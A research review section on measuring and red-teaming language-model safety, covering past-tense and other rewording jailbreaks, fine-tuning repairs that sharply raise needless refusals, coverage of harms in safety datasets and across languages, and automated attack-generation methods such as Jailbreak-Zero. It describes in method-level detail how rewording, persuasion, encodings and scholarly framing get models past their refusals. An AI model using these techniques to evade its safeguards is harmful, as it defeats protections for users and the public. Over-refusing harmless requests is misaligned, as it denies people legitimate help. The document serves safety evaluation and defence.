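Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested whether training on past-tense examples would teach a model to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of half of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other half. They mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation to keep the model from refusing everything, and measured needless refusals on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

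| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense success, up to 20 tries | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The examples closed the gap, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. The mix with 2% refusals was arguably the best compromise.

The fine-tuned model refused past-tense versions of requests that weren't in its training data, so the refusal transferred from one harm to another once the data included past-tense wording. But the model may have learned a cruder rule, such as refusing any question about how people did something. The study didn't include a separate set of harmless questions about the past, which would have tested this.

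*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) ran the same 20-rewrite probe on four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters, and success rates ranged from 28% to 51%. It then tested several repairs, after which needless refusals were often more common than in the earlier study. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with needless refusals measured on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

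| Repair | Past-tense success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 12.9% |
| Fine-tuning, 5% refusals | 47% | 38.8% |
| Fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 0% | 98.5% |
| DPO | 49% | 15.0% |
| ASGuard | 8% | 70.5% |

With 30% refusals, fine-tuning stopped the attack by making the model refuse almost everything that sounded dangerous. With 5%, it tripled needless refusals and barely reduced the attack's success.

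ASGuard is more targeted. Park and colleagues look for attention heads (small components that pass information between tokens) that play a part only when a past-tense attack succeeds. They learn how to scale the output of those heads so that the model refuses, fine-tune the model with the scaling in place, and then remove it. This was a better compromise than heavy fine-tuning, but the model still refused most of the harmless requests in that test. A developer who repairs one wording at a time may cause similar over-refusal with each repair, and there is no complete list of wordings.

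### Which changes of wording matter

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) wrote 440 unsafe requests as plain instructions, spread evenly over 44 categories, and reworded each in 20 ways. The table shows how much each kind of rewording raised or lowered compliance across eight models, in percentage points.

| Change to the request | Change in compliance |
|---|---|
| Question instead of instruction | −13 to +2 |
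| Slang | −11 to +12 |
| Uncommon dialect | −4 to +14 |
| Misspellings | −2 to +12 |
| Role play | −4 to +30 |
| Technical terms | +8 to +19 |
| Persuasion (five techniques) | 0 to +67 |
| Encodings and ciphers (four) | −68 to +16 |
| Translation (five languages) | −58 to +60 |

Technical terms raised compliance in every model, and persuasion did so in nearly every case. When the request included a misrepresentation, GPT-4o's compliance rose from 30% to 95%. But persuasion also adds a reason to comply, such as an expert's supposed endorsement, so it isn't a pure paraphrase, and a model may be responding to the new claim as well as the new wording.

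Phrasing the request as a question slightly lowered compliance in six of the eight models and raised GPT-4o's by two points. Most models changed by only one or two points, well within the margin of error for 440 requests. These results make it even less likely that the past-tense rewrites worked just because they were questions, although the two studies used different requests and numbers of tries.

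Most of the models replied to encoded requests with nonsense, which Xie and colleagues count as a refusal because it doesn't help with the request. Most of the drops in compliance for encodings therefore don't reflect better refusals. Mistral 7B complied with 67% of the plain requests and almost none of the encoded ones. GPT-4o could apparently read two of the four encodings, and its compliance rose by 12 and 16 points on those two. Some translations probably had the same problem, since weaker models complied much less in less widely used languages. A tester can check for this by sending harmless requests in the same encoding or language. If the model can't answer those either, its failure to answer the harmful ones isn't evidence of safety. A more capable successor may understand the harmful requests and fail a probe that the older model appeared to pass.

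### Paraphrase probes on newer models

Models released since 2024 have the same weakness. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), GPT-5.1 gave safe answers to 45.8% of requests in the present tense, 15.8% in the past tense and 60.0% in the future tense. The past tense was again the riskiest, but here the future tense was safer than the present. The present-tense figure is so low that the requests or the scoring must have differed a lot from the 2024 study's, so the figures can't show whether models have improved. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) also found that the past tense worked better than the future tense on image generators.

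garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities, now includes past- and future-tense probes. Its documentation mentions that reported success is higher with more variation, which is another reason to state the number of tries. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a garak test in which Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B passed only 46 of 256 past-tense attempts. For Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct, AVID lists 39 passes out of 256. These results are weak evidence because the detector only checks whether an answer opens like a refusal. A harmless history lesson would count as a failure. The entries also give no results for direct requests.

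*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports a stronger test. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and prepared a blunt version of each, a direct version, and an indirect version that only implied the aim. Two judge models checked that the versions had the same intent and differed in explicitness as planned. Two people confirmed this, although they had some trouble telling the direct versions from the blunt ones. Gemma-4-31B then responded to each version eight times.

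| Version | Requests answered at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|
| Blunt | 12 (1.9%) |
| Direct | 71 (11.0%) |
| Indirect | 340 (52.6%) |

Every version had the same number of tries, so persistence can't explain the difference. Karne also addressed the objection that an indirect request may simply be milder. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. Two judge models compared those answers with the original request, and for 297 of the 344 (86%) both rated at least one answer harmful. Softening the wording may therefore have removed the harm in up to about one case in seven, but in most cases it did not. The main results were similar on Qwen3-32B.

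*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* covers more models, 31, but its rewrites change more than the wording. It hides a known harmful request inside a scholarly task, such as settling a theological dispute or interpreting a rambling memoir. Judged by a majority vote of three models, direct requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and rewritten ones about 55%. The theological version worked best, at 65%, and the memoir worst, at 37%. A model that fails may not have detected the harm, or it may have detected it and still prioritized the scholarly task, so this is a less direct measure of sensitivity to wording than Karne's.

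*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* reports that rewritten requests succeeded about 17% of the time against Anthropic's models, around 42% against OpenAI's and Qwen's, and over 65% against several other developers' models. These large differences show that safety training doesn't have to result in narrow refusals.

All these failures show that models learned to refuse a narrower range of wordings than their developers intended. They don't show that safety training made the other wordings more likely to get harmful answers, because they come from finished models. In Karne's test, safety training would have had that effect only if Gemma had answered fewer than 53% of the indirect requests without it. This seems unlikely, since Del Pinal and colleagues' model gave harmful answers to more than 90% of the test requests before its safety training.

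### When the rewrite removes the harm

A rewrite can also get an answer because it no longer asks for anything harmful. In Jordan's study, six models responded to prompts from ten public benchmarks, and Jordan picked out requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. These came from the benchmarks' harmless and controversial prompts, not the clearly harmful ones. Most asked for something the user could use, such as instructions, code or a message to send.

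Jordan had 265 of these requests rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic and put each rewritten request to a model four times. The models answered 263 of them every time. Because the models had refused the original requests only some of the time, Jordan calculates that about 29 would have been answered all four times by chance if the rewriting had made no difference.

In the sick-note example, the equivalent rewrite would turn a request for a forged note into a question about why employers require notes. The topic is the same, but the answer contains nothing to give to an employer. A tester who treated such rewrites as paraphrases, and every answer as a successful attack, would report a 99% success rate for models that had done nothing wrong. The judge therefore has to compare the answer with the original request.

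Past-tense rewrites can have this problem in a milder form. A question about how people used to do something may produce a historical summary that leaves out the working details a tutorial would include. The judges in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's study were given the original request, so they should have rejected many of these summaries, but the difference between 65% and 88% suggests that a good number of answers were borderline. The attack was also less effective on very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event.

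Jordan's experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from new wording alone, because none of its paraphrases asked for the same usable thing as the original. The models already gave inconsistent responses to these requests, so even a small change of tone might have been enough to change some of the responses. A fuller test would use four versions of each request: the original, a paraphrase that asks for the same thing, a request for an explanation that keeps as much of the original wording as possible, and a reworded request for an explanation. Comparing them would show how much the wording and the thing requested each contribute to a refusal.

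## How much of the range of harms does a safety dataset cover?

Probes show how a model handles particular requests. Without running a model, evaluators can also measure how much of a stated range of harms the safety data covers. Harms with few examples in the data may be worth testing first, but coverage has so far been only a rough guide to how a model behaves.

AI developers rarely publish their safety training data, so most coverage studies examine public benchmarks. The studies' results apply to training data only to the extent that developers draw on the same sources.

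### Three measures

The simplest measure is the share of a taxonomy's categories that appear in the dataset at all. If the taxonomy has $K$ categories and the dataset has $n_k$ items in category $k$, then

$$\text{presence} = \frac{\left|\{k : n_k > 0\}\right|}{K}$$

A single item is enough to make a category count as present. Balance also takes into account how evenly the items are spread. With $p_k$ as the share of items in category $k$,

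$$\text{balance} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares, and the exponential turns it into an effective number of categories. Balance equals $K$ when all the categories are the same size and 1 when every item is in the same category. Here are three invented datasets of 1,000 prompts, measured against a taxonomy of four categories:

| Prompts per category | Presence | Balance |
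|---|---|---|
| 250, 250, 250, 250 | 100% | 4.00 |
| 970, 10, 10, 10 | 100% | 1.18 |
| 500, 500, 0, 0 | 50% | 2.00 |

The third measure needs no categories. The evaluator collects a reference set $R$ of harmful prompts and counts how many of them lie close to some item in the dataset $D$:

$$\text{reach}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\left|\{r \in R : \min_{d \in D} \text{dist}(r,d) \le \varepsilon\}\right|}{|R|}$$

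The distance comes from an embedding model, a small language model trained to turn texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. One common distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists, so texts with identical meanings are at distance 0. The evaluator chooses the cut-off $\varepsilon$.

Suppose a dataset's only item is a request for a forged sick note, and the reference set has four prompts at these invented distances from it:

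| Reference prompt | Distance |
|---|---|
| The same sick note, reworded | 0.15 |
| A forged landlord's reference | 0.35 |
| A forged bank statement | 0.45 |
| A threat to a neighbour | 0.80 |

The dataset covers 25% of the reference set at a cut-off of 0.2, 50% at 0.4 and 75% at 0.5. Reporting several cut-offs is more honest than picking one.

Embeddings also track topic more closely than harm. A harmless question about why employers ask for sick notes could easily lie closer to the dataset than the forged landlord's reference does. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives a real example of two requests for the same technical figures about igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. An embedding model would almost certainly place them close together, so data near either one would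 count as covering both.

### Harms in the law but not in the benchmarks

The two category measures depend on where the taxonomy comes from. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a taxonomy drawn from 8 government regulations in the European Union, the United States and China and 16 policies from 9 AI companies. The taxonomy lists 314 specific risks in 45 broader categories. The paper checks how many of the 45 categories three widely used benchmarks contained.

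| Benchmark | Categories present | Presence |
|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 32 of 45 | 71% |
| HEx-PHI | 23 of 45 | 51% |
| HarmBench | 12 of 45 | 27% |

SALAD-Bench combines eight earlier datasets but still lacks 13 of the 45 categories. All three benchmarks omit automated decision-making, non-consensual nudity, deterring people from taking part in democracy, disrupting social order, unfair market practices and sowing division. Twenty-one categories appear in at most one of the three benchmarks.

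Coverage could be much lower than 71% if measured by specific risks. In the extreme case, a dataset with only one risk from each of 32 categories would cover 32 of the 314 risks, or 10%.

Zeng and colleagues then built a benchmark with prompts for all 314 risks. Language models drafted 1,873 basic prompts, about six per risk, and people reviewed and edited them. Reworded versions brought the total to 5,694. The benchmark covers every listed risk by design, but the list contains only risks that a regulator or company had already written down. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar point out in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) that the major regulations predate AI agents. A list based on them is therefore likely to include few harms like the blackmail in Anthropic's agent tests.

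*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that pointing an automated attacker at a fixed set of harms searches that set more thoroughly but doesn't reveal what is missing from it. Most benchmarks test a fixed set of this kind. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 test only known risks defined in advance. Only two look for entirely unforeseen risks, and only 72 state which risks they leave out.

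A dataset can also include a category of harm but cover it poorly. Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite published tests of whether an early version of GPT-4 would reveal an email address from earlier in its prompt. It did so 0% of the time when simply asked, 51% after one example of a model revealing such an address, and 84% after three. A benchmark with only the first kind of prompt would count as covering privacy but would not detect these leaks.

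Several benchmarks can share the same narrow approach. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found nine benchmarks that focus mainly on harms that arise when agents interact. All nine run in a sandbox with restricted tools, and only two measure safety and usefulness together.

### Which harms get the most examples

Xie and colleagues measured how evenly ten earlier safety datasets covered different categories of harm while building SORRY-Bench. They merged the datasets' own category lists, split vague categories such as "illegal activities" into specific ones, and had GPT-4 sort every item. Four of the researchers read the items that fit no category and revised the list, repeating the process until they agreed that the list, by then 44 categories long, needed no more changes.

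Fraud, system intrusion, sexual content and social stereotypes had far more items than most other categories. Self-harm had less than a third as many as fraud, and crimes against animals and violations of personal data also had few. After removing duplicates and poor items, the researchers didn't have enough material for ten good prompts in every category, so they wrote many new ones. Only 26 of SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts are identical to earlier ones. Its balance is exactly 44 because each of its 44 categories has ten prompts.

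This taxonomy is good for finding imbalances but bad for finding omissions, because the researchers built it from the same datasets they use it to measure. If a harm was missing from all ten, they would have had no leftover examples of it to read. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from laws and policies.

OpenAI's safe-completions paper gives category shares for about 9,000 safety-related prompts that OpenAI sampled from ChatGPT use to test its models. The last column is each category's contribution to the entropy.

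| Category | Share $p$ | $-p \ln p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 67.13% | 0.268 |
| Hate | 13.65% | 0.272 |
| Sensitive information | 9.81% | 0.228 |
| Erotic | 9.41% | 0.222 |

The contributions add up to 0.990, so the balance is $e^{0.990}$, or about 2.69 out of 4. But "illicit" covers harms from ordinary wrongdoing to cybercrime and biological weapons. If OpenAI had divided it into five equal categories, the balance of the same prompts would be 7.92 out of 8. Balance figures are therefore comparable only between datasets that use the same taxonomy.

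Covering every harm equally isn't always the right goal, since people ask for some harms much more often than others. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 4.9% of hate prompts. Hate requests are nearly three times as common, so the estimated number of failures in use is about six times as high for hate. This weighting ignores severity, which matters a great deal for rare but catastrophic harms.

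Developers who know which categories have few examples can add more. *StepSafe* (2026) gives a rare before-and-after account of training data made up of records of agents at work. The agents seldom made certain kinds of mistake, so red-teaming added 512 unsafe records, each with a harmless counterpart. The share of faulty reporting grew 7.9-fold and the share of failures to respond to incidents grew 3.2-fold, while the largest categories lost share. A category that started with almost no records may still be small after growing this much.

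### Clusters of similar prompts

Embeddings can also show how datasets differ, without the need for a taxonomy. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, pooled prompts from five safety datasets, including AILuminate and WildGuardMix. Part of WildGuardMix went into Olmo 3's training. They embedded each prompt, compressed the embeddings to two dimensions and used an algorithm to group nearby points.

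They judged the groupings by their silhouette score. For each prompt $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other prompts in its own cluster and $b(i)$ its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max(a(i),\,b(i))}$$

The silhouette score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean better-separated clusters. With six clusters, the average score was 0.472 in one run and 0.470 and 0.455 in others. A prompt with a score near 0.47 is roughly half as far from its own cluster as from the nearest other cluster, so the clusters are distinct but not sharply separated.

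The count of six clusters is partly a choice. A second method suggested five, but Bennion and colleagues preferred six because existing taxonomies had led them to expect more. GPT-4 then named each cluster based on four of its prompts. The labels included hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning.

WildGuardMix concentrated on self-harm and GretelAI on privacy. These two datasets also had the longest prompts, with medians above 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 for the other three. Some of the separation may therefore reflect length and style rather than the kind of harm. Compression to two dimensions can also distort distances.

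A map like this can show where one dataset has few prompts and another has many. If a developer trained only on GretelAI, for instance, the self-harm cluster would be an obvious place to test. But a harm that all five datasets omit has no prompts, so it can't form a cluster.

### The same harm in another language

A dataset may cover a category of harm in English but not in another language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people the test designers had in mind and the people who use the system.

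*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, treating each language in a dataset separately. In the table, "native" means that at least some of the material originated in that language, and "adapted" means that native speakers adjusted a translation to their culture.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
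| Hate speech | native | native | native |
| Harassment | native | native | native |
| Self-harm | none | adapted | native |
| Extremism | none | native (partial) | translated |
| Sexual content | translated | adapted | native |
| Misinformation | translated or synthetic | native | translated |

If translations count, the dataset covers four of the six harm categories in Hausa and all six in Swahili and French. If only native material counts, it covers two in Hausa and four each in Swahili and French. The stricter count is probably more informative for self-harm and sexual content, because people often discuss them using euphemisms that a translation from English would miss.

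The amount of data available in a language doesn't fully explain these results. Swahili, unlike French, has native data on misinformation because researchers studied a particular Kenyan election.

Translation quality can also differ within one project. UbuntuGuard, a 2026 dataset, used the same process for Hausa and Swahili and set a minimum quality score of 70. Its translated policy documents scored 93.30 in Swahili but only 66.37 in Hausa, and the Hausa documents were released anyway. The Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the problem was specific to the policies.

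Onuoha and colleagues opened the files, counted the items, and found that the published counts were unreliable too. One Swahili collection is advertised as having 101,014 items but consists of three older collections, and tweets from the same pool appear in four of the audited datasets. Another dataset's paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but only 300 are available.

Reusing earlier work also affects which harms a dataset covers. Red-teamers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) often relied on earlier datasets or taxonomies for variety in their data instead of planning it themselves. Some also filtered prompts with existing safety classifiers, which removes prompts about harms those classifiers weren't built to recognise.

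### Does coverage predict behaviour?

The best evidence comes from experiments that deliberately left a category of harm out of the training data. In Del Pinal and colleagues' study, training on a broad mix of harms greatly reduced harmful answers about chemical and biological weapons, and training on harassment alone produced more than half of that reduction.

*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) found, in three models of similar size, an internal signal for harm in general and further signals for particular categories, which could also trigger refusals. These findings suggest that training on one category might protect against others by strengthening the general signal, though each category's own signal might still require examples from that category. The study didn't test this explanation by varying the training data.

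In OpenAI's safe-completions paper, GPT-5 was safer than o3 in all four categories, and two-thirds of the test prompts fell into one of them. This is weak evidence that imbalance in training data is harmless, because the paper doesn't give the corresponding shares for the training data and the two models differ in many other ways.

OpenAI's comparison of refusal training with safe-completion training is more useful here, because the two models were otherwise matched and had the same amount of safety training. The safe-completion model was as safe or safer in most categories, but slightly less safe on openly malicious requests in the illicit category. A developer can therefore change a model's safety by training on the examples differently, without adding more.

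Because the test set is uneven, a change in a small category can also be hard to see in the overall average. A ten-point rise in unsafe answers about sensitive information would raise that average by only about one point.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training data directly, although in a model that generates images. They trained one version on a collection of about 8 million images, 1.2% of which were unsafe, and another on the same collection without the unsafe images. Each version then generated 10,000 images, mostly from prompts designed to elicit unsafe ones. With the unsafe images in the training data, 20.6% of the generated images were unsafe, compared with 16.6% without them.

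| Category | Share of unsafe training images | Change in output (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons or drugs | 37.5% | +0.80 |
| Nudity | 27.9% | +1.83 |
| Violence | 14.3% | +0.49 |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | +0.81 |
| Hate | 3.2% | −0.12 |
| Animal cruelty | 1.6% | +0.35 |
| Disasters | 0.8% | −0.09 |
| Criminal planning | 0.7% | +0.04 |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | −0.05 |

Across all nine categories, larger categories tended to have larger effects, with a rank correlation of about 0.70 between share and effect. Friedrich and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a category's share doesn't predict its effect. Weapons, the largest category, support this because they added less than half as much as nudity, but they are more of an exception than the rule. Perhaps the model can learn what a weapon looks like from images that the safety classifier accepts.

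Chance may also partly explain a difference of under one point in a single category. Five versions trained without unsafe images differed only in their random seeds, yet their average rates of unsafe output ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%.

These were examples for the model to imitate, whereas safety data for a language model usually shows what to avoid, so the result can't be assumed to hold for language models. It does show the limits of counting harmful items. Unsafe output from the version with no unsafe training images rose by another 8.7 points after further training on about 3,000 images that four classifiers all rated safe.

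Tests of finished language models give weaker evidence. Automated decision-making is missing from all three benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues checked. When they asked 22 models to decide whether someone qualified for a loan, most did so without any warning about using the decision in practice. Few of the datasets behind SORRY-Bench include legal advice, and most models give it. Nearly all models refuse most requests for harassment, by contrast.

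This pattern could arise even if coverage had no effect. Dataset makers and model developers may both think legal advice poses little or no risk, so the makers leave it out and the developers allow it. A fairer comparison would use harms that people rate as equally serious but that appear in different numbers of examples.

The language results have a similar weakness. Onuoha and colleagues cite a test in which a model refused about 90% of English probes but only 40% of Hausa ones. The test used 14 probes per language, so the difference is about seven probes, and the model may have been worse at Hausa in general.

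Onuoha and colleagues also note that in 2023, translated jailbreaks in Swahili got unsafe answers from one model about 83% of the time. By 2026, developers had largely stopped single-message attacks, but longer conversations in languages with little data still got harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time. The researchers think this fits the shortage of realistic conversations in the data. The evidence would be stronger if the same conversations got harmful answers less often in languages with plenty of data.

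### Working without the training data

An outside evaluator can still make a useful list of harms that the safety data may have left out. Company policies and laws are a good start, as Zeng and colleagues showed. But the training data may contain no examples of a harm that a developer's policy is meant to prevent.

The evaluator can then compare the list with other taxonomies, of which at least 74 exist. Galdon Clavell and colleagues link theirs to 18 outside frameworks and include known ways for a harm to occur even when they have no test for them yet, such as the leak of one customer's data to another. Including these untested entries is better than leaving them out, because the next evaluator can see which tests to add.

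Incident reports can reveal harms that no policy mentions. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, notes concerns that taxonomies based on regulation or theory miss failures in real use, and points to several studies that built theirs from databases of AI incidents instead. These databases are also incomplete, because they include only harms that someone noticed and reported. Evaluators can also search for harms without a fixed list.

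The next step is to sort the examples in public safety datasets into the resulting categories, with people reading any the classifier can't place. A category with few examples in many public datasets is more likely to have few in a private one, because developers often reuse public data. But a company may have filled the gap privately, so a shortage in public data is only a reason to test the category.

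With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, an evaluator can check which harms the safety data covers. They could sort the safety examples into Zeng and colleagues' 45 categories, pick categories of similar severity, some with few examples and some with many, and test the model on both groups before and after each training stage.

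## How do evaluators search for harms that nobody has listed?

Evaluators usually look for unlisted harms by having one language model write large numbers of tests for another. They still have to give the first model a starting point, such as a list of risks, a written policy, a rule of conduct or an invented situation. A vaguer starting point allows more unexpected findings but makes it harder to tell what the search has missed.

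An early example is *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), in which one model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them and a classifier picked out the harmful answers. This uncovered tens of thousands of failures without handwritten tests. The researchers also found the chatbot reciting memorised training data and inappropriately giving out real phone numbers. They don't claim the method finds every serious problem, and it can only find failures that the classifier flags.

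### Filling in a list from the top down

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, start from a list of harms and make it as detailed as they can. Their method, HARM, begins with eight broad risk categories, including privacy, misinformation and high-stakes professional advice. They used an existing list of nearly 600 terms for bias and had GPT-4 build similar lists for the other seven categories. The full taxonomy has 71 themes, 274 groups within them and 2,255 specific terms.

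GPT-3.5 turned the terms into about 128,000 test questions, an average of 57 per term. Some questions are direct, while others use a hint, a realistic story, role play, a false premise or a moral dilemma. The program keeps adjusting which terms it picks so that each gets a similar number of questions.

Zhang and colleagues asked six models 24,250 of these questions and had GPT-3.5 rate the safety of the answers. Two of the models started from the same pretrained model, Llama 2 7B. Alpaca had learned to follow instructions without any safety training, while Llama-2-7B-Chat had repeated rounds of human feedback and red-teaming. The table gives their safety scores out of 100.

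| Risk category | Alpaca | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 37.0 | 96.5 | +59.4 |
| Unethical behaviour | 43.3 | 97.0 | +53.7 |
| Privacy | 44.0 | 86.1 | +42.1 |
| Physical and psychological harm | 57.2 | 91.4 | +34.2 |
| High-stakes advice | 63.9 | 78.4 | +14.5 |
| Bias | 75.5 | 89.2 | +13.7 |
| Misinformation | 67.1 | 79.3 | +12.2 |
| Environmental and social ethics | 66.0 | 76.2 | +10.2 |

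The safety-trained model did better in every category, so the results show no sign of displacement at this level of detail. It improved least on environmental and social ethics, although it had plenty of room to improve there. Zhang and colleagues suspect that differences like this come from the mix of data used in safety training. However, the two models differ in more than their safety training, and a broad category can hide a rise in one specific harm.

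They also took 3,808 of the questions that another model, Zephyr-7B, had answered badly, added them with better answers to its roughly 62,000 DPO pairs, and retrained it. The retrained model was safer on HARM's questions and on two outside datasets, but it refused 16% of a set of harmless questions, up from 2.8%.

HARM can find unlisted harms within its eight categories because GPT-4 is good at listing similar concepts within a topic, but HARM is unlikely to find a harm outside those categories. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy may miss some malicious intentions and that HARM tests only what models write, not what they do as agents.

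### Searching from a written policy

In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) replace the list of examples with the 14 policies of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. Each policy defines a kind of unsafe answer. An attack model receives one policy, with no advice on tactics, and writes 20,000 prompts that might lead to a violation. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, answers each prompt five times. A prompt counts as successful only if Llama Guard marks all five answers unsafe.

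Because the attack model chooses its own topics, a high success rate could come from thousands of versions of one trick. Hu and colleagues therefore use three more measures. For $P$ policies in one language, the first two are

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \mathbf{1}\big(\text{ASR}_p > 0.1\big), \qquad \text{diversity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} n_p$$

Coverage here is the share of policies for which more than 10% of prompts succeed, after near-copies are removed. Diversity is the average number of topics, $n_p$, that a clustering algorithm finds among up to 1,000 successful prompts for each policy. Fidelity compares the perplexity of the prompts with that of real users' messages. Perplexity is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. If real messages have a perplexity of 20 and the attack prompts 40, fidelity is 0.5.

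| Attack model | Policies covered | Success rate | Topics per policy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Fine-tuned on its successes | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Fine-tuned for variety and natural wording too | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Fine-tuning the attack model on its own successes more than doubled the success rate but slightly reduced the number of topics. Removing near-duplicates from the fine-tuning data and adding pairs that favoured natural wording lowered the success rate somewhat but produced many more topics, which is more useful for finding unlisted harms.

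Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the attack model on the nine policies it could already cover, then tested it on the other five as unseen policies. Success rates rose two- to fourfold on both groups, though they fell again on the unseen policies when training used more than about 3,000 examples per policy. The attack model had evidently learned something general about getting past the target's refusals. However, the five policies were unseen only by the attack model, since people had already written them and Llama Guard could already apply them.

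They also retrained the target to refuse each round's attacks before starting the next round. After two rounds, the success rate had fallen from 21.1% to 13.7% for the attack model without fine-tuning, and from 48.4% to 39.4% for an attack model that they updated each round. The updated model's successful prompts still covered about 300 topics per policy.

New topics in the later rounds may be a sign of displacement, or the updated attack model may have found weaknesses that were there all along. The averages don't show whether any single harm rose. Running the last round's prompts on the original target would help to tell these explanations apart.

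The method's most striking results come from a fixed list of 200 harmful behaviours. With up to 30 prompts per behaviour, it got GPT-4o to produce 99.5% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%. These figures therefore measure persistence and provide little evidence about unlisted harms.

### Searching over kinds of question

No user may ever type a prompt that was written to defeat a model. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead look for categories of ordinary questions that often lead to bad answers. A category is a short description, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

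The researchers began with 1.4 million real user messages from public datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each message in ten sentences covering its topic, tone, style and format. The researchers used these descriptions to train one model to propose realistic categories and another to write realistic questions within a category.

To define bad answers, they took 12 principles from Claude's constitution, including that the assistant should not be sexist, support illegal behaviour or advocate AI supremacy. For each principle, they trained a reward model that gives higher scores to worse violations. A category's score is the average over 16 questions $x_i$ and the target's answers $y_i$:

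$$R(c) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} r(x_i, y_i)$$

One of their two search methods, query-category iteration, then works as follows:

1. The category model proposes random categories, the question model writes a question for each, and the target model answers.
2. The reward model scores the answers, and the program keeps the five questions with the worst ones.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes what those five questions have in common. This description becomes a new category.
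4. The question model writes more questions from the whole description, from parts of it and from new random categories. The program again keeps the five worst results and returns to the third step.

Testing parts of a description separately helps show which features trigger the misbehavior. If the target model misbehaves on numbered lists about prison life but not on other numbered lists, the topic is a more likely cause than the format.

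The other method, category-level reinforcement learning, trains the category model to propose higher-scoring categories. It doesn't change the question model, so the questions stay natural. Rahn and colleagues compared both methods with random sampling from the category model, using 102,400 questions to the target in each search. The table shows the best category's score for two of the targets, averaged over three searches.

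| Principle and target | Random sampling | Reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supremacy, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.9 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| AI supremacy, GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.5 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Illegal activity, Llama 3.1 8B | −2.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Illegal activity, GPT-4.1 Mini | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Religious discrimination, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Religious discrimination, GPT-4.1 Mini | −1.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

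The scores have no natural unit and can be compared only within a single principle, so they don't measure the share of answers that break a rule. Both methods beat random sampling in every setting tested. Reinforcement learning often ended slightly ahead, while query-category iteration needed fewer questions to get close. The same reward model guided each search and scored its result, so some of the advantage may come from exploiting that model's mistakes.

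The categories themselves are more persuasive. Rahn and colleagues added a filter that rejects questions openly asking for bad behaviour, and the searches still found many failures:

- GPT-4.1 Mini, asked for prison survival items, often recommended illegal weapons and other contraband.
- Claude Opus 4.1, asked for business ideas in the "grey market" for cars, which is unofficial but legal, often suggested serious crimes such as insurance fraud.
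- Llama 3.1 8B, asked in Chinese for a long timeline of future technology, often predicted that AI would rule or eliminate humanity.
- Claude Sonnet 4, asked for an essay on the Spring Festival, reminisced about its childhood in China.

Each of these breaks a principle the researchers had written down, but a tester working from a list of crimes would be unlikely to ask about prison survival items. The method is therefore best at finding unexpected situations in which a known kind of harm occurs.

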